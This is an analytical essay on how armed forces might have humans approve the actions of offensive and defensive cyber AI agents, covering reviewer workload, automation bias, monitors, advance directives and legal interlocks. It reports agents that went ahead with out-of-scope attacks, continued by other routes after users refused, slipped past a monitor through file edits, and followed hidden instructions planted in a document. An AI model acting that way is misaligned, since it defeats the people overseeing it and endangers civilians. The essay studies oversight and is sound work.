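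Operators can give the agents initial triggers that set what and where to attack. These triggers encode judgments made in advance, and they could be as narrow as a list of targets or as loose as a description of them. A scenario that vendors saw in June suggests a loose trigger. After someone loads the tool onto a laptop, it finds other possible targets on the same network by itself and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. The published accounts don't describe anyone approving those targets.

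Defenders might notice any request for approval, so a stealthy agent has good reason to send few. But an agent may take thousands of small steps and only one that disables anything, and a short request before that step would add little to its traffic. The Army also wants the agents to work in air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. Getting approval is harder there because the agent may have no way to ask, so planners must either decide beforehand what it may do or have it do nothing when it meets something unforeseen.

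Experts who spoke to The Intercept worried about civilian networks on the way to the target, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*. Hyrum Anderson, co-founder of the AI security firm Abundant, asked whether an agent might go through an American water utility "because that's where the adversary has staged its command and control" and take the utility down too. This case is harder than mistaken identity because the adversary really would be using the utility's machine, so an agent looking for hostile software would correctly identify it. Whether to disable the machine depends on what else it does, which might include keeping the water clean.

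William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation made a broader objection. He said people trust a 19-year-old corporal with live ammunition because the corporal knows enough about the world to sense when he probably shouldn't do something, and that public AI technology lacks this knowledge. This is only partly right about recent models, because some agents in the 2026 tests recognised that an attack was harmful or out of scope but went ahead with it anyway.

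The Army received 65 technical papers for the programme and narrowed them to five, according to Tom's Hardware. KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE*, citing Gizmodo, reports that the Army chose one candidate on 8 October for a future contract. Nobody has shown that a working tool exists. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions, including one about how it would prevent unintended damage. It is unclear whether the triggers would specify individual systems, and whether an agent would need permission before disabling one.

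Officials describe their current practice very differently. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, has stressed that a human is in the loop, as Novotny did for Cyber Command, and in October he said this is true of all its agents' work for now (MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). In August he had told reporters that his staff ask every day whether a risk is one "that a human should be answering" or one an agent can answer, and that humans were still responsible for all of it (DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents*). But Eubank also wants to loosen the limits step by step as the agents prove themselves, and the Army may eventually want minimal oversight. Someone who only starts the agent could also count as being "in the loop", but would add nothing when the agent encounters the water utility.

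### Fifty reviewers or three

Even a force that wants its agents to consult a person may not have enough reviewers. Suppose it runs 200 agents and each sends 3 requests an hour. At 5 minutes each, those 600 requests take 50 hours of work every hour, so the force needs 50 reviewers on shift, or about 210 on the payroll to cover the whole week. If a software filter settles most requests and sends only 5% to a person, the remaining 30 take two and a half hours to review, so 3 reviewers on shift are enough.

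Five minutes is close to what some analysts already get for each alert. In *Advancing Security Operations Through Agentic AI*, Mark Maglin of the contractor ECS Federal reports that analysts at the company's security centre each face more than 2,500 alerts per month, or roughly one every four minutes of working time. He was presenting the company's AI agents as the remedy. Deciding whether to attack something, however, ought to take longer than judging an alert.

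Three reviewers would be busy 83% of the time. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about seven minutes before a reviewer opens a request. A fourth reviewer would cut that to about one minute. Real waits would probably be longer, because agents running on the same model tend to get stuck on the same things at the same time.

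Five minutes is also too short to seek new intelligence, which was the reason for asking a person. If three of the 30 requests need an hour each, the force needs six reviewers, some of whom must be lawyers or analysts.

The filter settles 570 requests an hour. It decides whether a system counts as unforeseen, whether a service looks civilian, and whether an effect is large enough to report. Whoever wrote or trained the filter made these targeting judgments in advance, perhaps without recognizing them as such. If the filter treats a clinic's router as part of the air-defence unit's equipment, the reviewers will never be told about the clinic.

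Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a filter of this kind for office tasks. Their monitor records what an agent does and where the contents of each file came from. It caught 107 of 120 violations. When the researchers withheld part of the activity record, its catch rate for violations that build up over several steps fell from 86% to 64%. A force working in someone else's network would usually have only a partial record.

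Anthropic's filter for its coding agent, Claude Code, misses 17% of actions in which the agent oversteps and wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary ones, according to the company's own figures, quoted in the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which the filter missed 81% of risky actions. Many got through because the agent carried them out by editing files, which the filter did not check.

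If 12 of the 600 hourly requests were unsafe, a filter with a 17% miss rate would let through about two an hour, and one with an 81% miss rate about ten. The testers chose hard cases, so 81% is too pessimistic for routine work, but unforeseen systems are mostly hard cases. For the part of the job that a list can cover, planners could use a fixed rule that sends every unlisted address to a person. This rule would miss no unlisted addresses, but it would send reviewers many more requests.

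### Trust in a machine's advice

An agent that asks permission to attack a server is in effect recommending the attack. People often trust a machine's recommendations too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured overtrust in AI in two simulated drone campaigns, with 135 and 423 participants. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had shown an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Accuracy fell from 72%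 to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second.

These people were civilians who had only a shaky memory to rely on, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right, so deferring to a partner who seemed competent was not very foolish. They also deferred less often when they had been confident to begin with. A reviewer who has only the agent's request would be in much the same position as they were, and a second source of information about the server would improve it.

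Military training seems to help people resist wrong advice from an AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tail. They compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, the estimates were about 8% and 18%.

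Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in 44% and 45% of trials, which is also dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. They say its combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew overruled it. An officer could make the same mistake by overruling an agent that correctly reports that a hospital uses the target server.

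The experiment could not measure how often people fail to act because a machine raised no alarm, since participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. This kind of failure may be the more serious error for runtime approval, because an agent that wrongly concludes a machine is on its list sends no request, and the reviewer assumes all is well.

Professionals doing their own jobs may do better than either group. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studied experts doing tasks in their own field, whereas many of the nine paid online workers to judge things they had no knowledge of or stake in. But experts may still have too little time to judge well. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, an article on drones that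 accompany fighter jets, warns that a pilot choosing from a rapidly generated list of targets could overlook a civilian aircraft on it.

### Approving an agent's actions

Recent experiments come closer to a reviewer's actual job. Hossain and colleagues also had 80 volunteers approve or refuse an office agent's requests, 960 decisions in all. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know what happened earlier. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

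| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. With only 20 people per screen, the gap between the last two rows could be chance. With each of those two screens, reviewers approved 7 of 30 violations that ran through several intermediate steps. A cyber agent's request to restart a database on an approved server would be such a violation if the hospital's system relies on that database through two other machines.

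Half the requests in this experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic tested people who had no such reason. It hid one dangerous command among the routine prompts of a coding session, and 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) stopped it, according to the software blog Hyrax. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's filter stopped 89% of the same commands, though the company calls it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Anthropic designed the test and published the results to explain why it was making the filter the default, so an outside replication would be welcome.

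In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click "approve" all day and stop paying close attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the prompts are probably for safe commands. Hyrax points out that the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do seem to read when the decision is big enough. A commander might likewise think harder about one request to enter a hospital's part of a network than about 40 requests for the steps inside it, but the agent would then decide those 40 steps itself.

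*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had switched off approval prompts, and in 31 the prompt hadn't told the user what the command would do. The reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they can't show how often prompts prevent it.

Deciding in advance which actions will need approval can also backfire. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of those 7, and people who saw only the actions a model had flagged blocked 53.9%. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked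 about 40%.

The third group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked, they approved two thirds of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action individually. Yan's data do not establish why, but people who have already written rules may feel protected. Some approvals may also have been reasonable, since everyone in the third group whom the assistant asked let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, which seems harmless. But the "never" rules blocked all 31 of the actions they covered. Planners who already know they would refuse something should write the refusal into the tasking rather than rely on someone to refuse it when asked.

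The same logic applies to a person who reviews what a filter catches. A filter that catches 83% of unsafe actions stops all of those if it blocks everything it catches. If it instead sends them to reviewers who approve 24% of unsafe requests, only 63% of unsafe actions are stopped, and if the reviewers approve 55%, only 37% are. (The figures come from unrelated studies, so this is an illustration.) These reviewers can only release actions the filter would have blocked. Releasing lawful operations is a military gain, but adding the reviewers also creates some risk to civilians, so they are worth having if those operations matter enough to justify it.

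To add protection, reviewers would also have to check at least a sample of what the filter let through. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 20% of developers logged or audited their coding agents' actions. Reviewers would also have to check that the agent abides by refusals. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent continued with a different approach. If a commander refuses the route through the third country, the refusal has to cover every other route through that country too, and software outside the agent has to enforce it.

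### When speed matters

The usual objection to runtime approval is that people are too slow. Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, who oversees the US Army's networks, said the Army defends them at human speed while adversaries work "at machine speed", according to TechRadar's *US Army's AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*. He was talking about defence, where the objection is strongest. AFCEA, an association for military communications, reports that the Army invited 14 companies to the Pentagon to discuss how to respond to thousands of simultaneous autonomous attacks. One result was Project Griffin, which is meant to detect and counter intrusions before a human operator has to intervene.

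People cannot meet to decide on thousands of actions in a minute. But a Griffin agent works on the Army's own network, where the Army knows most of the systems, can look up the rest, and suffers most of the harm from a mistake. If the agent cuts off a laptop that turns out to be clean, someone can reconnect it, so commanders can sensibly authorise that action in advance. The Army is still deciding which responses to allow, and Eubank asked whether "we as humans" are ready to let the agent act (The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*).

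Attackers often work through other people's computers, so the machine sending the hostile traffic is likely to be an unforeseen system and may well belong to a bystander, such as a clinic. Blocking the traffic on the defender's own network usually removes the most urgent danger, which leaves time to find out who owns the machine before striking back at it.

In a planned offensive operation, the attacker chooses when to begin. The newest OpenAI model in AISI's December test needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over a simulated network. One half-hour pause for approval would have added about 3% to that time, and four would have added 13%. According to Just Security, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code in 2025 to automate 80 to 90% of a campaign against about thirty targets. The group got most of the benefit of automation while still leaving some of the work to people.

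Waiting gives defenders more time to find the agent. If their chance of finding it is 1% an hour, a half-hour pause adds half a percentage point to the attacker's risk, and a twelve-hour pause adds about 11 points. Occasionally even a short delay is too long, for instance when defenders have already noticed the agent, or when the server has to go down as the aircraft cross the border. Planners can avoid part of the problem by sending the agent in a few days early to explore and raise its questions, then having it wait for the signal. It would then have found the hospital's booking system on Tuesday, three days before the planned raid.

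A pause for approval can even be useful in a crisis, because it gives someone a chance to mention that the two governments have started talking. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief warns that when one side's AI reacts to the other's, the time for diplomacy shrinks from hours to milliseconds, though milliseconds is an exaggeration for operations that take most of a day.

Planners also have to decide in advance what the agent does when nobody answers a request for approval. If it may proceed after ten minutes, it will act on requests that a busy shift hasn't read. If it must treat silence as refusal, the force will lose some targets, mostly when it has the most agents running.

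## Where do armed forces and scholars draw the line?

Armed forces and scholars have proposed several ways to divide decisions between an agent's tasking and a person on shift, based on different criteria. Army Cyber Command decides task by task what an agent may do alone, while a policy that the US Army is considering would depend on how bad the situation has become. Hardly any of the proposals include a rule for a request for approval that nobody answers.

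### Permission by task

Army Cyber Command builds its agents through Task Force Lexington, a group of eight to ten civilians and service members that it set up in April 2026. DefenseScoop reports that the group took about 45 days to create agents that copy human workflows, and that by August the command had 17 mission elements searching the Defense Department's networks every day. Each agent learns one human job, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst (someone who works out how to get into a network). It must qualify for the job before it gets a mission, according to TechRadar, and staff correct and retrain it when it makes a mistake.

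A governance board within the command decides which tasks an agent may later do unsupervised, as Riley Ceder reported for Military Times in October. For now, people supervise every task. Each team of agents checks in daily with a human team, which reviews its work, according to MeriTalk. The published accounts don't cover what would make an agent stop and ask between check-ins, or what it would do if the human team didn't reply.

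An agent can do a lot between daily check-ins. Eubank, the head of the command, said an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, it does about three months of the officer's work in a day, far more than anyone can read in a morning. This may not matter much for analysis, because someone can still withdraw a bad report before anybody acts on it. But if an agent disables a server at noon, a check the next morning is too late to prevent it.

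A more serious objection is that the board judges an agent's skill at a task, while targeting concerns a particular machine. An agent may have shut down 200 test servers without an error, and the board would still not know whether the next server runs a hospital's bookings. The command could reply that newly qualified human operators don't validate targets either. That is a good reply as long as the agent keeps to a target list, but not once it meets an unforeseen system.

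(Eubank's staff have deliberately avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of cost. The failures of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 are therefore only indirect evidence about the command's own agents.)

### Permission by circumstances

On 27 April 2026, the U.S. Army had technology executives work through a fictional crisis in the Indo-Pacific. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and CrowdStrike among the participants. In the scenario, an adversary used AI to launch attacks that adapted faster than human defenders could respond, according to the Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*.

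Breaking Defense reported that the Army was considering a "risk continuum", a policy that would give agents more autonomy as the threat grows. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, suggested that a force under heavy attack in a conflict might have "a different risk appetite" than in peacetime. Eight months earlier, he had told Breaking Defense (2025) that he personally thought a human should be "the actual decision maker" at some point.

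Pugh's two statements are compatible if a human decides beforehand how far the agent may go. He described roughly this arrangement in October, when he said that agents in Project Griffin, the Army's planned system for automatic defence, would respond within parameters prescribed by a human operator, or together with the operator. The severity of the attack would determine how wide those limits are. The Army has not settled when an agent would have to request approval, or what it should do if it gets no answer.

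An adversary could exploit such a policy by flooding the defenders with low-effort, noisy attacks to push them into their wartime setting. It could then send an attack that seems to come from a clinic and wait for the automatic response. Supervision would also be loosest during a crisis, when a mistake is most likely to be seen as deliberate.

A better argument for the continuum than speed is that an alarm is much more likely to be real in wartime, when attacks are more common. Pugh said the Army's monitoring software detects malicious activity with a success rate of about 90%, according to The Vanguard USA. Suppose this means it catches 90% of attacks, and that it also raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. On a quiet day with 10,000 events, of which 10 are attacks, it produces 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. If 1,000 of the 10,000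 events are attacks, it produces 900 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so about 91% are real. It therefore makes sense to let an agent act on these alarms in wartime.

This works for defence because attacks on the Army's network increase in a war. Real targets in an enemy's network don't increase in the same way, so an offensive agent's matches are no more reliable than before. The urgency of a war also doesn't make a clinic's server a military objective.

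Legal scholars have argued for a different sliding scale, called context-based control, in which the amount of human supervision depends on the agent's surroundings. An agent could work alone where targets are easy to recognise and civilians are few. The usual example is Stuxnet, which looked for one rare configuration of equipment. Where military and civilian systems mix, as they do on most of the internet, people would have to take part while the operation runs. People would also set the intensity of force beforehand. They would keep the decision to respond in self-defence, because an attacker can make an attack appear to come from a third country. They would need enough training to understand the agent's output.

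The two scales can point in opposite directions. In a war fought through a crowded city's networks, the risk continuum would loosen supervision because of the danger to the force, and context-based control would tighten it because of the danger to everyone else. (The ICRC's proposed limits are stricter than either, since they would keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether.)

Context-based control is weak because the agent may discover the context before any person does. In the hypothetical operation, the maintenance server appears from its file to be a simple target that an agent could handle alone. By the time the agent finds the hospital's booking system, it is already working without supervision. Some people have proposed a digital version of the red cross emblem to mark medical systems, which would help if hospitals used it and agents recognised it reliably. An easier remedy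 is to let the agent reclassify a network as more crowded than the planners thought, but never as less crowded. Context-based control also does not settle who makes the first classification or what the agent does while it waits for a person.

### Orders written beforehand

Sometimes nobody can take part during the operation because the agent is out of contact or acts too fast. For such cases, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive" in *Meaningful Human Command*. A commander would use it to record decisions and limits for an autonomous system before deploying it. The idea comes from medicine, where patients sign advance care directives to record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

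The commander would work through many scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and decision scientists. They would slow the simulation down for fast systems, such as those used in cyber defence, so people could examine each decision. They would speed it up for slow systems, such as an undersea drone on a long patrol. The signed directive would describe the system, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out and their parameters, the commander's goals and risk tolerance, and who is responsible for what. It would also require records for later review. Devitt suggests that a senior commander should generally understand each directive under their command and accept ultimate responsibility.

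During the period the directive covers, the agent compares what it finds with the scenarios in the directive and carries out the decisions that people made for them. It doesn't ask anyone anything, so no question can go unanswered. Devitt lists counter-cyber operations among the less controversial uses of autonomous weapons, but she doesn't endorse any particular use and leaves the directive's detailed contents to each state.

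She raises the strongest objection herself. Much medical evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes and few conversations are deep enough to cover every combination of illness and treatment. She warns that war planners should take this evidence seriously. She also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

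Devitt replies that people can limit a machine to a small set of functions, and that it won't depart from the agreement or from the actions they authorised. That was reasonable to assume about conventional software in 2023. After the incidents of 2026, nobody can assume it about agents built on language models, so a directive needs something outside the agent to enforce it.

Another problem with the medical comparison is that a patient's directive usually guides a relative or doctor, who can apply it to a situation the patient never imagined. An agent that is out of contact has to interpret its instructions alone.

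*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to enforce such a document. Under its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a planner writes a mission plan in the ordinary military format and pairs its paragraphs with rules that software can apply. A separate program, the "legal interlock", checks each significant action against those rules before the agent takes it. The interlock can allow the action, deny it, escalate it to a named person, or forward it to a central server for a decision.

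Several details would be useful for a cyber agent. The agent can't suppress an escalation, and if the person approves, the interlock carries out exactly the action they saw. Any machine-learning component can make the limits stricter but can't turn a refusal into permission, much like the one-way rule for context. A plan can require several designated officers to approve certain kinds of attack. If an agent copies itself, as the Army wants its ECHOTRIBBLE agents to do, each copy needs its own registration and can't have wider permissions than the original. If the agent asks too many questions, the plan can narrow its permissions or require a second approver, which at least responds to the problem of reviewer load.

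The clearest rule for military use concerns lost contact. Blycha and colleagues describe an imaginary search-and-rescue drone that flies through mountains where it will probably lose its link. An onboard chip applies the mission's limits without the link, and the drone's authority expires when it reaches those limits. But they set no deadline for answering an escalated request and don't explain what happens if no answer comes. The action would presumably stay blocked until the authority expires.

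AULA is more useful for enforcing a rule than for deciding what the rule should be. Blycha and colleagues leave judgments of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. They also acknowledge that anything the rules omit is unconstrained. If the plan permits an attack on the maintenance server and does not mention hospitals, the interlock will allow the attack.

Some evidence supports keeping rules outside the model. Blycha and colleagues cite tests by Ben Kereopa-Yorke and others, who put a layer of fixed software around ten AI models that answered questions for a government. The models' refusal rates differed by as much as 95.9 percentage points without the layer and by at most 21.9 with it. This suggests that a force could replace the model inside its agent with less disruption if the rules are outside the model. But the tests were about giving advice, and a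 follow-up study excluded agents from its recommendations. AULA is still in simulation, and there are no published results on whether it reduces harm.

For an offensive cyber agent, the main difficulty is where to put the interlock. A drone can carry a chip that its owner controls, but an agent on a captured server has only the enemy's hardware. Blycha and colleagues concede that a software agent on uncontained infrastructure has no equivalent to that chip. If a force has a connection to the enemy network, the best option seems to be to keep both the agent's model and the interlock on its own machines and send only individual commands into the network. This doesn't work in an air-gapped network, where the agent has to carry its rules with it and the defenders may be able to alter them.

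### Watching and stepping in

*AI-Cyber Operations*, published by Just Security in August 2026, proposes eight guardrails for the American programme in which officials approve cyber operations by private firms against criminal groups. The researcher who wrote it, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects these firms to use agents. The guardrails are not written for armed forces, but most of them could apply there too.

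One proposal would allow a narrower set of targets, only those where the benefit of acting clearly outweighs the risks, including the risk that the agent goes wrong. Operators would monitor agents in real time and could use built-in controls to constrain them or shut them down. Before the agents were used, the government would test them on realistic simulated networks, and senior officials and political leaders would decide whether to certify them. They would notify congressional committees of each decision, including refusals. Tamper-proof logs would let investigators reconstruct what happened.

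Officials would set the limits here, and the agent would not have to ask for approval. People watch it and step in if they see something wrong, so it carries on if they are not paying attention. An agent that needs runtime approval would instead be held up by an inattentive reviewer, provided that silence counts as refusal.

Monitoring is difficult because the agent acts quickly. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour, it will take about 33 more before an operator notices a problem, even if noticing takes only two minutes. The author asks for "scalable" monitoring technology, which presumably means software that watches the agent and alerts a person. Such software would shorten the delay, but the operator would then depend on it to notice the hospital. The software could also pause the agent whenever it raises an alert, so that the agent would need the operator's approval to continue.

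Narrowing the target set also helps less than it might seem to, because the proposal would limit the entities an agent may act against, not the individual machines. A criminal group or an air-defence unit may use hundreds of machines, some of which belong to other people. An official could carefully select one group without deciding anything about a particular server. The proposal does present its guardrails as a minimum for now, to be adjusted if methods of controlling agents improve.

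### The three discoveries

The agent in the hypothetical operation finds a hospital's booking system on the approved server, a second server that seems to do the same job, and no open route except through a neutral country. Suppose the planners filled in everything a scheme requires but foresaw none of this. The entries below are inferences from each scheme's rules, since nobody designed the schemes for this case.

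| Scheme | Hospital on the approved server | Second, unlisted server | Route through a neutral country | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Force Lexington at present | Ask, perhaps only at the daily check | Ask, perhaps only at the daily check | Ask, perhaps only at the daily check | No public answer |
| Risk continuum | No answer yet | No answer yet | No answer yet | No answer yet |
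| Context-based control | Ask | Ask | No answer | No answer |
| Advance control directive | Proceed | Stop, unless the directive permits that type of target | Stop if the directive limits the area, otherwise no answer | The agent doesn't ask |
| AULA | Proceed | Stop, unless it belongs to a permitted class | Stop if the route leaves the permitted area | No deadline, but authority expires at the plan's limits |
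| Just Security guardrails | Proceed unless someone steps in | Proceed if the air-defence unit is an approved target, unless someone steps in | Proceed unless someone steps in | Carry on |

If the mission plan contained a target list, AULA's interlock would block an attack on the second server. But Blycha and colleagues suggest that a military plan should fix "target classes", and a second maintenance server would probably belong to the same class as the first, in which case the interlock would permit the attack. The written schemes can handle the neutral country more easily, because planners can set a geographic limit without predicting which country the agent will try to cross. The agent would still have to determine where each machine is.

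The written schemes handle the discovery of the hospital worst. The agent has permission to attack that server, so a program that checks permissions finds nothing wrong. The discovery affects the reasons for that permission, which are recorded in the target file and not in the rule. Devitt comes closest to dealing with this. She would have the system identify any difference between what it finds and the baseline data in the directive, but she doesn't specify which differences should stop it.

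Planners could build the reasons for approval into the rule by approving the server only while it matches its file. If the server runs a program the file doesn't list, the agent has to ask for approval, and it withdraws if it hears nothing within an hour. This rule would have caught the booking system even if no one had thought of hospitals. But it would also catch every routine software update, and these are so frequent that a busy force would probably end up ignoring the requests or relaxing the rule. The planners could limit the rule to programs with users outside the air-defence unit, but then the agent would have to work out who the users are.
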